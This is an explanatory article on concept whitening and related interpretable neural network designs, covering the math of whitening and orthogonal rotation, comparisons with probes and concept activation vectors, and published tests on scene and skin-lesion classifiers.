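# Concept whitening and other neural network designs with interpretable representations

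## Why hidden layers are hard to read, and the idea of shaping them in training

Concept whitening is a method of training neural networks so that single coordinates inside the network correspond to things a person can name, such as "airplane" or "bed". *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers. Like disentangled representations, prototype networks, concept bottleneck models and sparse language models, it changes the structure or training of a network so that people can read some part of it. The more common practice, called post-hoc interpretation, is to train a network for its task alone and analyse it afterwards. The difficulties of post-hoc interpretation are the main reason these other designs exist.

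### Layers, activations and the latent space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. In image networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it slides over the picture. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error.

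A hidden layer with 512 neurons turns each input into 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. This is the layer's latent space, and each of its axes is the activation of one neuron. Chen and colleagues write the whole network as f(x) = g(Φ(x)), where Φ maps an input x to its point in the latent space and g maps that point to a predicted label. The training error depends only on g(Φ(x)), so two different pairs of Φ and g that produce the same outputs have the same error, and minimising it does not favour either pair.

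Hidden layers would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues point to neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves and little else. They also report that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Two separate mechanisms can prevent a neuron from standing for one thing, and they call for different remedies.

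### Turning the axes without changing the output

Take a hidden layer with two neurons. The activation h₁ measures how strongly a picture shows wings, and h₂ how strongly it shows water. The next step computes a score for "seaplane" as 3h₁ + h₂. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, which gives two new activations:

h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

Change the next weights from 3 and 1 to √2 and 2√2. The score becomes

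√2·h₁′ + 2√2·h₂′ = (h₁ − h₂) + 2(h₁ + h₂) = 3h₁ + h₂

so every picture gets exactly the score it had before. The neurons, however, have lost their meanings. A picture with wings and no water used to give the activations (1, 0) and now gives about (0.71, 0.71). A picture with water and no wings gives (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron responds equally to both, and the first goes up for one and down for the other. Anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would find neither "wings" nor "water".

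The rotation loses no information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the same 45-degree turn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The two directions remain at right angles, and turning them back restores the original neurons. Rotation is only one such change. Elhage and colleagues note that applying any invertible matrix M to a layer, and its inverse to the weights that follow, produces an identical model with entirely different axes.

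All this holds only where the next operation is linear. If a ReLU acts on each neuron before the weights do, it turns −0.71 into zero for the picture of water alone, and the rotated network gives a seaplane score of 2 instead of 1. The rotation has changed the output, so the choice of axes now matters. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases in the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its feed-forward blocks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so their axes are privileged. Its residual stream, the running sum that every block reads from and adds to, has no such step, so a concept there may lie along any direction. A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons in such layers still respond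 to several unrelated things.

### More features than axes

One explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has axes. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but any number can fit if they overlap. For example, a layer can store three features that are never negative along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly. When all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. Overlapping storage is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together.

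Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

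It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons respond to several features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Rotation and noise during training are rival explanations, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The cause matters for anyone who wants readable neurons, because a suitable rotation fixes a layer whose axes are merely rotated but can't give every feature its own axis when there are more features than axes.

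### Tools for reading a finished network

Three post-hoc tools serve as the usual points of comparison for networks with built-in meaning.

The simplest method for reading a hidden layer is the linear probe. A researcher feeds labelled inputs through a trained network, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from them. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, a linear rule can recover the label from that layer's activations.

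*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses concept activation vectors. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of concept examples (pictures of stripes, say) from those of random examples, and the vector points from the random side to the concept side. The method then tests whether a tiny move along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Since a classifier will find some direction even for a meaningless set of pictures, researchers repeat the procedure with many random sets. In the check that *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes, they train further vectors to separate random pictures from other random pictures, and accept the concept only if its scores differ from those of the random vectors at p < 0.01. The random scores tend to lie near 0.5. Chen and colleagues object that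 the method presumes a latent space in which the members of each concept sit together in one easily separated region, and ordinary training does nothing to bring this about.

Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that need no labels. They expand an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuild h as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. They are trained to rebuild h accurately, with a penalty on the number or size of the non-zero entries. The extra length gives z room for features in superposition, and researchers then try to name each entry from the inputs that activate it. Many entries are much easier to interpret than neurons, but the evidence that they are the network's own features is weaker than their appearance suggests. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions hardly moved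 from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A network can hold information that plays no part in its output. Probes detect whether information is present, but readers easily take their success as evidence that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, notes that probing may show a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the property is involved in the predictions. Information can also be present without training. Shi and colleagues note that a linear rule can read broad families of functions of the input even from networks with random weights.

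In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, uses the information that a probe can find in its activations. They trained a linear classifier, the probe, to detect a grammatical property and deleted the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than guessing the most common label, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.12 per cent accuracy, against 59.25 per cent for guessing, but deleting this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. For detailed parts of speech, the probe reached 89.50 per cent, and the deletion cut word prediction from 94.12 to 12.31 per cent. Some of that drop came from the number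 of directions removed, since deleting the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.47 per cent.

The phrase result concerns only what a linear classifier can find in BERT's last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. When they repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's own training, the deletion did lower performance slightly, by 0.82 points, compared with 0.25 for random directions. Still, across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not track importance for the task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) found a similar mismatch with another method. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but swapping activations between inputs changed the behaviour as expected at only a few.

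Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention, in which researchers set an internal variable by hand and check whether the output changes as predicted. Testing with concept activation vectors comes closer to this because it measures the output's response, but only to an infinitely small change in the activations. Barez and colleagues group these vectors with probes among the methods that generally give no causal evidence.

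### Building the readable parts into the network

A network is interpretable by design if its builders give certain internal variables a stated meaning and the network uses those variables to make its predictions. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, likewise require that changing the readable component of an intrinsically interpretable model directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because removing it leaves the network's output unchanged. An ordinary neuron passes the test but has no stated meaning, so it doesn't meet the definition either. Rudin argued in 2019 for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have since proposed a formal definition and built the language model Steerling-8B to meet it.

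One way to get such variables is to align a layer's axes with labelled concepts. Concept whitening does this during training by rotating the axes to make them readable, which is possible when the task leaves the choice of axes open. Work on disentangled representations has tried to obtain meaningful axes without labels. Another way is to force the prediction through chosen variables. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from them. A prototype network uses the input's similarity to stored examples instead. The third way is to make the network sparse, so that each computation involves few enough weights or neurons for a person to trace. Sparsity directly affects superposition because it limits how many neurons can jointly represent a feature.

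Barez and colleagues separate constraints on meaning from constraints on structure, and reserve "interpretability by design" for the latter. Gao and colleagues include both, which is more useful for comparing what the designs achieve, but the two kinds have different limitations. Using named concepts requires someone to know beforehand which concepts matter, and people cannot discover an unlisted one by examining the network. A sparse network may contain unexpected features, but people then have to work out what they are. Many designs also add a residual channel, a path around the named concepts that preserves accuracy. Gao and colleagues still classify these as intrinsic designs, but acknowledge that their explanations match the computation less fully.

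### Four questions for every design

Giving a variable a name in training does not guarantee that the variable deserves it. Suppose a network has a unit labelled "airplane".

A unit labeled "airplane" is pure if it responds to airplanes and nothing else. If it also responds to an empty blue sky, its activation does not always indicate an airplane, and explanations that rely on it will sometimes be wrong.

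Chen and colleagues point out that, in an ordinary network, a unit that activates for a concept need not carry all, or even most, of what the network encodes about it. Suppose one unit responds only to airplanes and another responds to both airplanes and boats. Setting the first unit to zero would not make the network ignore airplanes, because the second would still carry information about them.

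Only interventions can show whether a model uses a concept represented in its hidden layers, and the degree of use can vary. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a language model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

Researchers usually name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but the name may be wrong because people are good at finding a theme in almost any collection. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent-looking patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. A stricter test is to give people the label and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to inputs they have not seen.

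## How a concept whitening layer works

A concept whitening layer transforms its latent space in two steps. It first centres and whitens the space, which gives every axis the same variance and removes correlations between axes. It then rotates the whitened space until some axes point towards the chosen concepts. Neither step depends on images, and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies both near the end of a network that classifies crystalline materials.

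### Two sets of examples

Training needs a main dataset, labelled for the task, and a separate set of representative examples for each of the k concepts. Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on Places365, a large set of photographs labelled by scene ("airfield", "bedroom"). They took their concept examples from MS COCO, where people had drawn boxes around objects, and cropped the pictures to those boxes, so the examples for "bed" were cropped pictures of beds. No picture needs both a scene label and a concept label, so a researcher can add a concept without relabelling the main dataset.

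As before, Φ(x) is the list of d activations that the layer produces for an input x. The aim is for coordinate j of the layer's new output to be larger for examples of concept j than for other inputs.

### Centring and whitening

A hypothetical layer has two neurons whose activations average (10, 10) over the main dataset, (12.20, 11.52) over airplane examples, and (10.40, 11.64) over bed examples. A common measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the airplane and bed averages is 0.996, although airplanes and beds have little in common. Almost all of that similarity arises because every point lies far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Subtracting the overall mean μ = (10, 10) leaves (2.20, 1.52) and (0.40, 1.64), and the cosine falls to 0.75.

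The cosine is still high because the cloud of points is stretched. The covariance matrix Σ describes the cloud's shape, with the variance of each axis on the diagonal and the covariances between axes elsewhere. If Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the two neurons have a correlation of 4/5, and the variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) but 1 perpendicular to it. Concept means tend to lean towards the direction of highest variance, whatever the concepts are. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust concept vectors taken from an ordinary network.

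Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, centres each channel and scales it to unit variance. In this case, the scaling divides both coordinates by √5, which leaves the correlation unchanged at 0.8 and the cosine at 0.75.

Whitening also removes the correlation. It multiplies the centred activations by a matrix W that satisfies

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Any such W gives WΣWᵀ = I, so the new covariance matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the example, W can have the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). This matrix shrinks the long direction to a third and leaves the short one alone. The airplane mean becomes

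(2/3 × 2.20 − 1/3 × 1.52, −1/3 × 2.20 + 2/3 × 1.52) = (0.96, 0.28)

and the bed mean becomes (−0.28, 0.96). The two are now at right angles.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition. Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening, which stretches or squeezes the data along the natural directions of the cloud and gives the matrix above. Cholesky whitening, another standard method, would send the same two means to (0.73, 0.68) and (−0.68, 0.73). These have the same lengths as with ZCA and are still at right angles, so the choice of method makes no difference once a rotation follows.

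Chen and colleagues present whitening as the step that separates the concepts, and with the numbers in the example it separates them perfectly. In general, whitening guarantees only that the axes are uncorrelated over the main dataset, not that the concept means are at right angles. The means are nearly at right angles when concepts exclude one another. In an idealised dataset of 100 equally common, very tight clusters, the cosine between any two whitened cluster centres would be −1/99. Concepts that often appear in the same picture do not form such clusters, and they cause problems later.

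### Computing the whitening matrix

The activations change throughout training, so the layer must recompute W for every mini-batch, the small random sample of data that one training step uses. An exact calculation is slow on graphics processors. Concept whitening borrows a faster approximation from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*. It divides Σ by the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 10 in the example, and calls the result Σ_N. Starting from P₀ = I, it then repeats

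P_t = ½(3P_{t−1} − P_{t−1}³Σ_N)

for a fixed number of rounds. P approaches the inverse square root of Σ_N, and dividing it by √10 gives W. After two rounds on the example, the variance along the long direction is already 1.00, but along the short direction it is 0.41. After five rounds it is 0.99.

The slower progress along short directions helps because directions with little variance may contain mostly noise, and exact whitening inflates them to the size of all the others. When Huang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training images in every step, the network trained less efficiently with exact whitening than with the approximation and did worse on test images.

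The inflation also affects how to interpret a whitened layer. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) studied the embeddings of trained encoders and reported that the leading directions carried 66 to 69 per cent of an embedding's norm before whitening and 9 to 27 per cent afterwards. The setting is different, but the same arithmetic applies to any whitened space, so a large value on a concept axis may come from a difference that was tiny in the original activations.

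### Choosing the rotation

After whitening, the layer multiplies by the transpose of an orthogonal matrix Q. The columns of such a matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a condition written QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Qᵀ turns or reflects the space without stretching it, so the data stay whitened. The complete layer computes

QᵀW(Φ(x) − μ)

Column q_j of Q is the direction in the whitened space that the layer reports on axis j. Write m_j for the average whitened activation over the examples of concept j. The method chooses Q to

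maximise q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + q_kᵀm_k, subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term is the mean activation of a concept's examples on that concept's axis. In the two-neuron example, the terms sum to 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92 if the whitened axes are not rotated. The best Q has the columns (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96), which rotates the axes by about 16 degrees. This rotation puts the airplane mean at (1, 0) and the bed mean at (0, 1), which raises the total to 2.

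Without the constraint, the method could increase the total indefinitely by lengthening the columns, or it could point two axes in the same direction. Whitening sets the main dataset's mean to zero on every axis, so a high mean for airplane examples is high relative to ordinary pictures.

The objective rewards alignment with a concept, however, and has no term that penalizes activation by inputs without that concept. If a picture of an empty blue sky activates the "airplane" axis, the objective does not fall. The method relies on the right angles between axes and the shape of the whitened data to keep unrelated inputs from activating an axis.

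Chen and colleagues class the choice of Q as a linear problem with quadratic constraints. Such problems are computationally intractable in general, but the form above is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If M is the matrix with columns m₁ to m_k and its singular value decomposition is USVᵀ, the best k columns of Q are those of UVᵀ. A gradual update still makes sense during training, because the means shift as the network learns and because the exact formula does not cover the score that Chen and colleagues use for images, which is not linear in q_j.

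### Alternating between the task and the concepts

Training alternates between two kinds of step. In a task step, the network receives a mini-batch from the main dataset, and gradient descent adjusts the weights before and after the layer to reduce the classification error, while Q stays fixed. The gradient passes through the calculation of μ and W, so updates to the earlier layers account for their effect on the whitening. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and W for use at test time, because a single picture is not enough to calculate a covariance matrix.

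A concept step follows every 20 task steps. The network receives a mini-batch from each concept's examples and computes their whitened activations. This step updates only Q and leaves all the weights fixed.

Ordinary gradient descent would break the constraint on Q. In the example, suppose that Q starts as the identity. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 would move its first column from (1, 0) to about (1.096, 0.028), which is longer than 1. Chen and colleagues instead use the Cayley transform, an update that always produces another orthogonal matrix. Let G be the gradient of the loss, whose column j is −m_j for a named axis and zero for any other. The update forms

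A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

and replaces Q by

(I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q

where η is the step size. A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and for every such matrix the factor in front of Q is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too.

In two dimensions the update is a rotation. Here A has the rows (0, 0.56) and (−0.56, 0). A step size of 0.1 turns the axes by about 3 degrees, and a step size of 0.51 turns them the full 16 degrees. At the solution A is zero, so the axes stop moving. A is also zero at the worst possible orientation, where both axes point directly away from their concepts. Chen and colleagues rely on the randomness of mini-batches to move Q away from unwanted stationary points like this one. They also smooth G over successive updates and search for a good step size at each one.

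The unnamed columns of Q have no gradient, but the update rotates the whole matrix, so they move too and stay at right angles to the named columns.

### From activation vectors to pictures

In a convolutional network, where each channel is a grid, the method treats every grid position in every picture as a separate sample with d activations. If the grids measure 7 by 7, a mini-batch of 64 pictures gives 3,136 samples. The layer applies the same μ, W and Q at each position and puts the results back into their grids. Channel j becomes a map of where in the picture the network detects something like concept j.

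Choosing Q requires one score per picture, and Chen and colleagues tried four ways of computing it from the map. A small object might produce a 4-by-4 map that is zero except for a single 4, and a uniform texture might produce one filled with ones.

| Score | Single 4, zeros elsewhere | All ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all values | 0.25 | 1 |
| Maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Mean of the positive values | 4 | 1 |
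| Mean of the maxima of 2-by-2 blocks | 1 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues chose the mean of block maxima because it handles both textures, which the plain mean favours, and objects, which the maximum favours. It behaves more like a maximum in deep layers, whose small grids contain few blocks, and more like a mean in early layers.

The choice of score affects what people see on an axis. In the second layer of one network, the pictures with the highest "bed" activation had warm colours when the score was the plain mean, but seemed to share boundaries between colours when it was the maximum. Before treating a pattern on an early axis as a discovery about the network, readers should check whether it also appears under a different score.

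### Replacing a layer in a finished network

A concept whitening layer normalises the mean and variance of each channel, as batch normalisation does, so it can replace a batch normalisation layer. Chen and colleagues take a network already trained for its task, replace one such layer and continue training. One further pass through the main dataset is usually enough, and accuracy stays close to the original.

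The extra training is necessary because the later weights were fitted to the old channels, which the new layer mixes. In these networks a ReLU usually follows normalisation, so adjusting the later weights cannot exactly undo the rotation, and the network has to learn to use the new axes. For the same reason, Q can affect task performance even though it adds no information.

### Turning the axes does not teach the concept

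The concept examples only select directions within the latent space and never adjust the weights that produce it. If the layer has no direction specific to airplanes, the concept step still labels the closest one "airplane". In the second layer of a scene classifier, the direction labeled "airplane" responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds.

A similar substitution occurs when the main dataset lacks the concept. Chen and colleagues found that tents could activate the "umbrella" axis, and that slats and wood textures could activate the "bench" axis.

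In a concept bottleneck model, errors in the concept predictions can train the earlier layers to recognise the concepts. Concept whitening doesn't apply this pressure, which Chen and colleagues regard as an advantage. Since nothing forces the network to learn airplanes as an intermediate step, people can place the layer at different depths to see how well the network represents airplanes at each one, or whether it needs the concept at all.

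This is an advantage for someone studying a network, but it makes an axis's label less informative, because the label identifies only the examples that guided the rotation. The rotation affects the network's weights indirectly, because each update to Q changes the input to later layers, and the next training steps on the main task adjust all the weights in response.

### Most axes remain unnamed

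Choosing k concepts fixes only k directions in the layer. With two concepts in a layer of 512 channels, any rotation among the other 510 axes leaves the objective unchanged. Those axes are uncorrelated, but the method doesn't give them a meaning, and later layers can use them without restriction.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether skin lesions were malignant, and assigned two of its 512 axes to "age under 20" and "size 10 mm or more". They estimated the importance of each axis by shuffling its values across pictures and measuring how much the error grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis was more important than about three quarters of the axes. The most important axis had not been assigned a concept, but it appeared to respond to the borders of lesions, judging by the pictures that activated it most.

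The finding was plausible because doctors use irregular borders as a warning sign, and Chen and colleagues proposed labelling borders as a future concept. However, they inferred what the axis represented by looking at its top pictures, the same post-hoc method used on ordinary neurons. Chen and colleagues say the layer gives some insight into what a network does but doesn't fully explain its computation, in exchange for flexibility. In the terms of the previous section, the unnamed axes form a wide residual channel.

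### Uncorrelated axes can still share information

Whitened axes can still depend on each other, because correlation measures only linear dependence. Suppose one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second always equals the first value squared, minus 2/3. Both have mean zero and they are uncorrelated, but the first value determines the second exactly. Scaling both axes to unit variance would complete the whitening without removing this dependence.

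In images, channels can share information in further ways, because whitening removes correlations between them only at the same grid position. The "airplane" channel in the middle of a picture can still be correlated with the "sky" channel near the edge. Also, the score that defines alignment reduces each map to one number, but the rest of the network receives the entire map. The pattern of values within an "airplane" map could indicate whether the picture also shows a bed, even if the score does not.

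Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, identified both gaps, between correlation and dependence and between score and map. They showed that these gaps matter in practice by recovering each of several concepts from channels assigned to other concepts or to none. Whitening therefore does not establish that information about a concept is confined to its own channel. Where concepts are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend training the network to minimise the mutual information between axes, which also captures non-linear dependence.

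### Concepts that occur together

A whitened layer cannot faithfully represent correlated concepts on separate axes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pictures contain sky and 100 contain an airplane, always against the sky. A perfect airplane detector and a perfect sky detector, each giving 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise, would have a correlation of 0.41. Whitening requires a correlation of zero, so at least one of the two axes must be an imperfect detector.

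A similar conflict arises in the rotation. Suppose the whitened means for "airplane" and "sky" both have length 1 and lie 30 degrees apart. Their axes must be 90 degrees apart, so the best compromise places each axis 30 degrees from its own concept's mean, on the side away from the other mean. The average airplane example then has a value of 0.87 on the "airplane" axis and 0.50 on the "sky" axis, while the average sky example has a value of 0.50 on the "airplane" axis. The direction labelled "airplane" equals 1.73 times the airplane mean, minus the sky mean, so it measures something closer to "airplane" with some "sky" subtracted.

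*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses the same tension in a network that has already been trained. It fits concept activation vectors while penalizing any that are not orthogonal, and notes that a penalty strong enough to dominate would most likely produce random orthogonal directions that don't match their concepts. Concept whitening avoids this because it picks the best-fitting set of orthogonal directions, but it can't use a smaller angle when that would fit the data better.

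Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping concepts into general topics and allowing correlation only between axes within the same topic. The covariance matrix would then be block diagonal, with one block per topic, and orthogonal subspaces would replace the single orthogonal axes. "Airplane" and "sky" could share one block, and "bed" and "pillow" another. Chen and colleagues left this proposal for future work. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) later took a related approach, keeping the whitening but changing the alignment step so that the positions of 21 concepts also preserve their places in a hierarchy.

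Allowing correlation within a block of concepts would let each axis follow its concept more closely, but the axes in that block would lose the separation that whitening was meant to provide. For example, a high value for "sky" would also be evidence of an airplane. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which concepts belong in the same block.

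## What tests of concept whitening have found

Chen and colleagues ran the first tests of concept whitening in 2020, on image classifiers. They checked how much the layer reduces accuracy, how well it separates concepts and whether the network uses the named axes. Other researchers have since measured concept purity more strictly and have used the layer in networks that analyze skin lesions, molecules and crystals.

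### Accuracy on scene photographs

Chen and colleagues put a concept whitening layer into four networks already trained on Places365 and trained each for one more epoch, or pass through the data. For each of five runs, they drew three concepts at random from the 80 object types in MS COCO. They repeated this with the layer at different depths and averaged the results. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of pictures for which the network ranks the right scene first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which it ranks the right scene among its top five.

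| Network | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Change in top-1 | Change in top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The layer's depth made little difference. ResNet50 scored 55.2 or 55.3 with the layer near the input and 54.6 to 54.8 with it near the output. The tables don't include results for the original networks after the same extra epoch of training, so the small gains may come from that training, which could also be offsetting a small loss caused by the layer.

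Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This was an easy test, because nearly all of the layer's axes still had no concept assigned to them.

### Separating the concepts

The separability test compares the directions of activation vectors. Chen and colleagues averaged the cosine between vectors for pairs of pictures of the same concept, and for pairs of pictures of different concepts. They then divided the between-concept average by the geometric mean of the two within-concept averages. A ratio of 1 means that the vectors for airplane pictures are as similar to those for bed pictures as they are to one another.

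In the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, with seven concepts, the average ratio was 0.94 for the standard network and 0.35 with whitening. A third network, with an auxiliary loss that trained its first few axes to classify the concepts, had a ratio of 0.85. A network can therefore learn to tell concepts apart while their activation vectors still point in similar directions. Before the division, the average cosine between different concepts was about 0.74 in both unwhitened networks and 0.05 in the whitened one.

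These figures imply that the typical cosine between pictures of the same concept is roughly 0.79 in the standard network (0.74 divided by 0.94) and roughly 0.14 in the whitened one (0.05 divided by 0.35). Whitening spreads airplane pictures away from pictures of beds and, to a lesser extent, away from each other. Rotating a set of vectors together doesn't change the cosines between them, so the improvement comes mainly from the whitening step and is not evidence that any axis lines up with its concept.

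### Purity measured by ranking

Chen and colleagues tested each axis using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the "airplane" axis, this is the probability that a randomly chosen airplane picture has a higher activation than a randomly chosen picture of something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They picked 14 concepts at random, trained axes for seven at a time, and tested each axis on held-out pictures of its own concept against pictures of the other 79 concepts.

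The scores rise with depth. In one set of runs, the score for "airplane" went from 0.818 in the second layer to 0.993 in the sixteenth, "bed" from 0.692 to 0.906, and "person" from 0.757 to 0.966.

Chen and colleagues compared the whitened axes with concept activation vectors, with vectors from a similar method called interpretable basis decomposition, and with the best single filter for each concept in an ordinary network. The whitened axes generally scored higher, though not for every concept at every depth. The comparison may have put the concept activation vectors at a disadvantage, because they were trained to separate cropped objects from whole scenes but tested on separating cropped objects from one another. The error bars come from splitting the test pictures into five parts, so they do not include differences between training runs.

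An axis can also have a high AUC while confusing two concepts. Suppose every concept has the same number of test pictures, and the "airplane" axis ranks airplanes perfectly above 78 other concepts but confuses them with kites. Its overall AUC could still be 0.993 even if its AUC against kites alone were about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

AUC also does not measure containment, the degree to which information about a concept stays on that concept's axis. It is calculated for one axis at a time, so it would not detect the leaks between channels that Mahinpei and colleagues found.

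### What an axis responds to, and whether the network uses it

The "airplane" axis with an AUC of 0.818 responds to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Colour is a useful clue to airplanes, so an axis can rank them well without detecting them. Chen and colleagues followed individual pictures through the network by moving the whitening layer to different depths. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reversed in the deeper ones. A sunset, with its warm colours, ranked high on "bed" in the early layers and rose on the "airplane" axis in later ones, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

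In another test, small patches of each picture were covered to find which part an activation depended on most. The "horse" axis depended on regions that look like horse legs in the twelfth layer and on the animal's body in the sixteenth.

None of this establishes that the classifier relies on the axis. Chen and colleagues checked this with their shuffling test, which divides the loss after shuffling by the original loss, so a ratio near 1 means that shuffling did little or no harm. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly raised the loss for the scene "airfield" but left the ratio for "bedroom" near 1. Because the test intervenes on the network, it is better evidence of use than any AUC. A ratio near 1 is less informative, because the unnamed axes may carry the same concept. The "age under 20" axis in the skin lesion classifier had such a ratio, so age may be irrelevant to the prediction, or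 the network may get it from other axes.

The skin lesion study used 9,058 images, 80 per cent of them for training. ResNet18's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, was 71.65 per cent without whitening and 72.26 per cent with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening may have acted as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting. But with about 1,800 test images, each figure has a sampling error of at least one point, so the result is better read as no visible loss of accuracy. Whitening produced a purer "age" axis than the post-hoc methods did, and all the methods were about equal for "size 10 mm or more".

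### Stricter measures of purity

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for information that a concept's representation should not contain. They define purity relative to the true labels. If airplanes usually appear with sky, even a perfect "airplane" unit will partly predict sky, and the scores should not penalise that.

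The oracle impurity score looks at individual representations. For each pair of concepts i and j, a small non-linear network learns to predict concept j from the representation of concept i, and its AUC on test data becomes entry (i, j) of a k-by-k matrix π. A second matrix, π*, uses the true label of concept i in place of the learned representation. The score is

(2/k) × ‖π − π*‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0 is best. Suppose there are two independent concepts, and each unit predicts its own concept perfectly. The "bed" unit gives no information about airplanes, but the "airplane" unit predicts beds with an AUC of 0.8, where the true labels would give 0.5. One entry then differs by 0.3, and the score is (2/2) × 0.3 = 0.3.

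The niche impurity score comes closer to measuring containment. For each concept, it sets aside the representations that correlate with the concept above some threshold, then measures the AUC with which the remaining ones jointly predict it. The score averages this AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means the remaining representations hold no information about the concepts, and 1 means they are enough to predict every concept. Both scores are defined only over representations assigned to concepts, so they miss anything a whitening layer stores on its unnamed axes.

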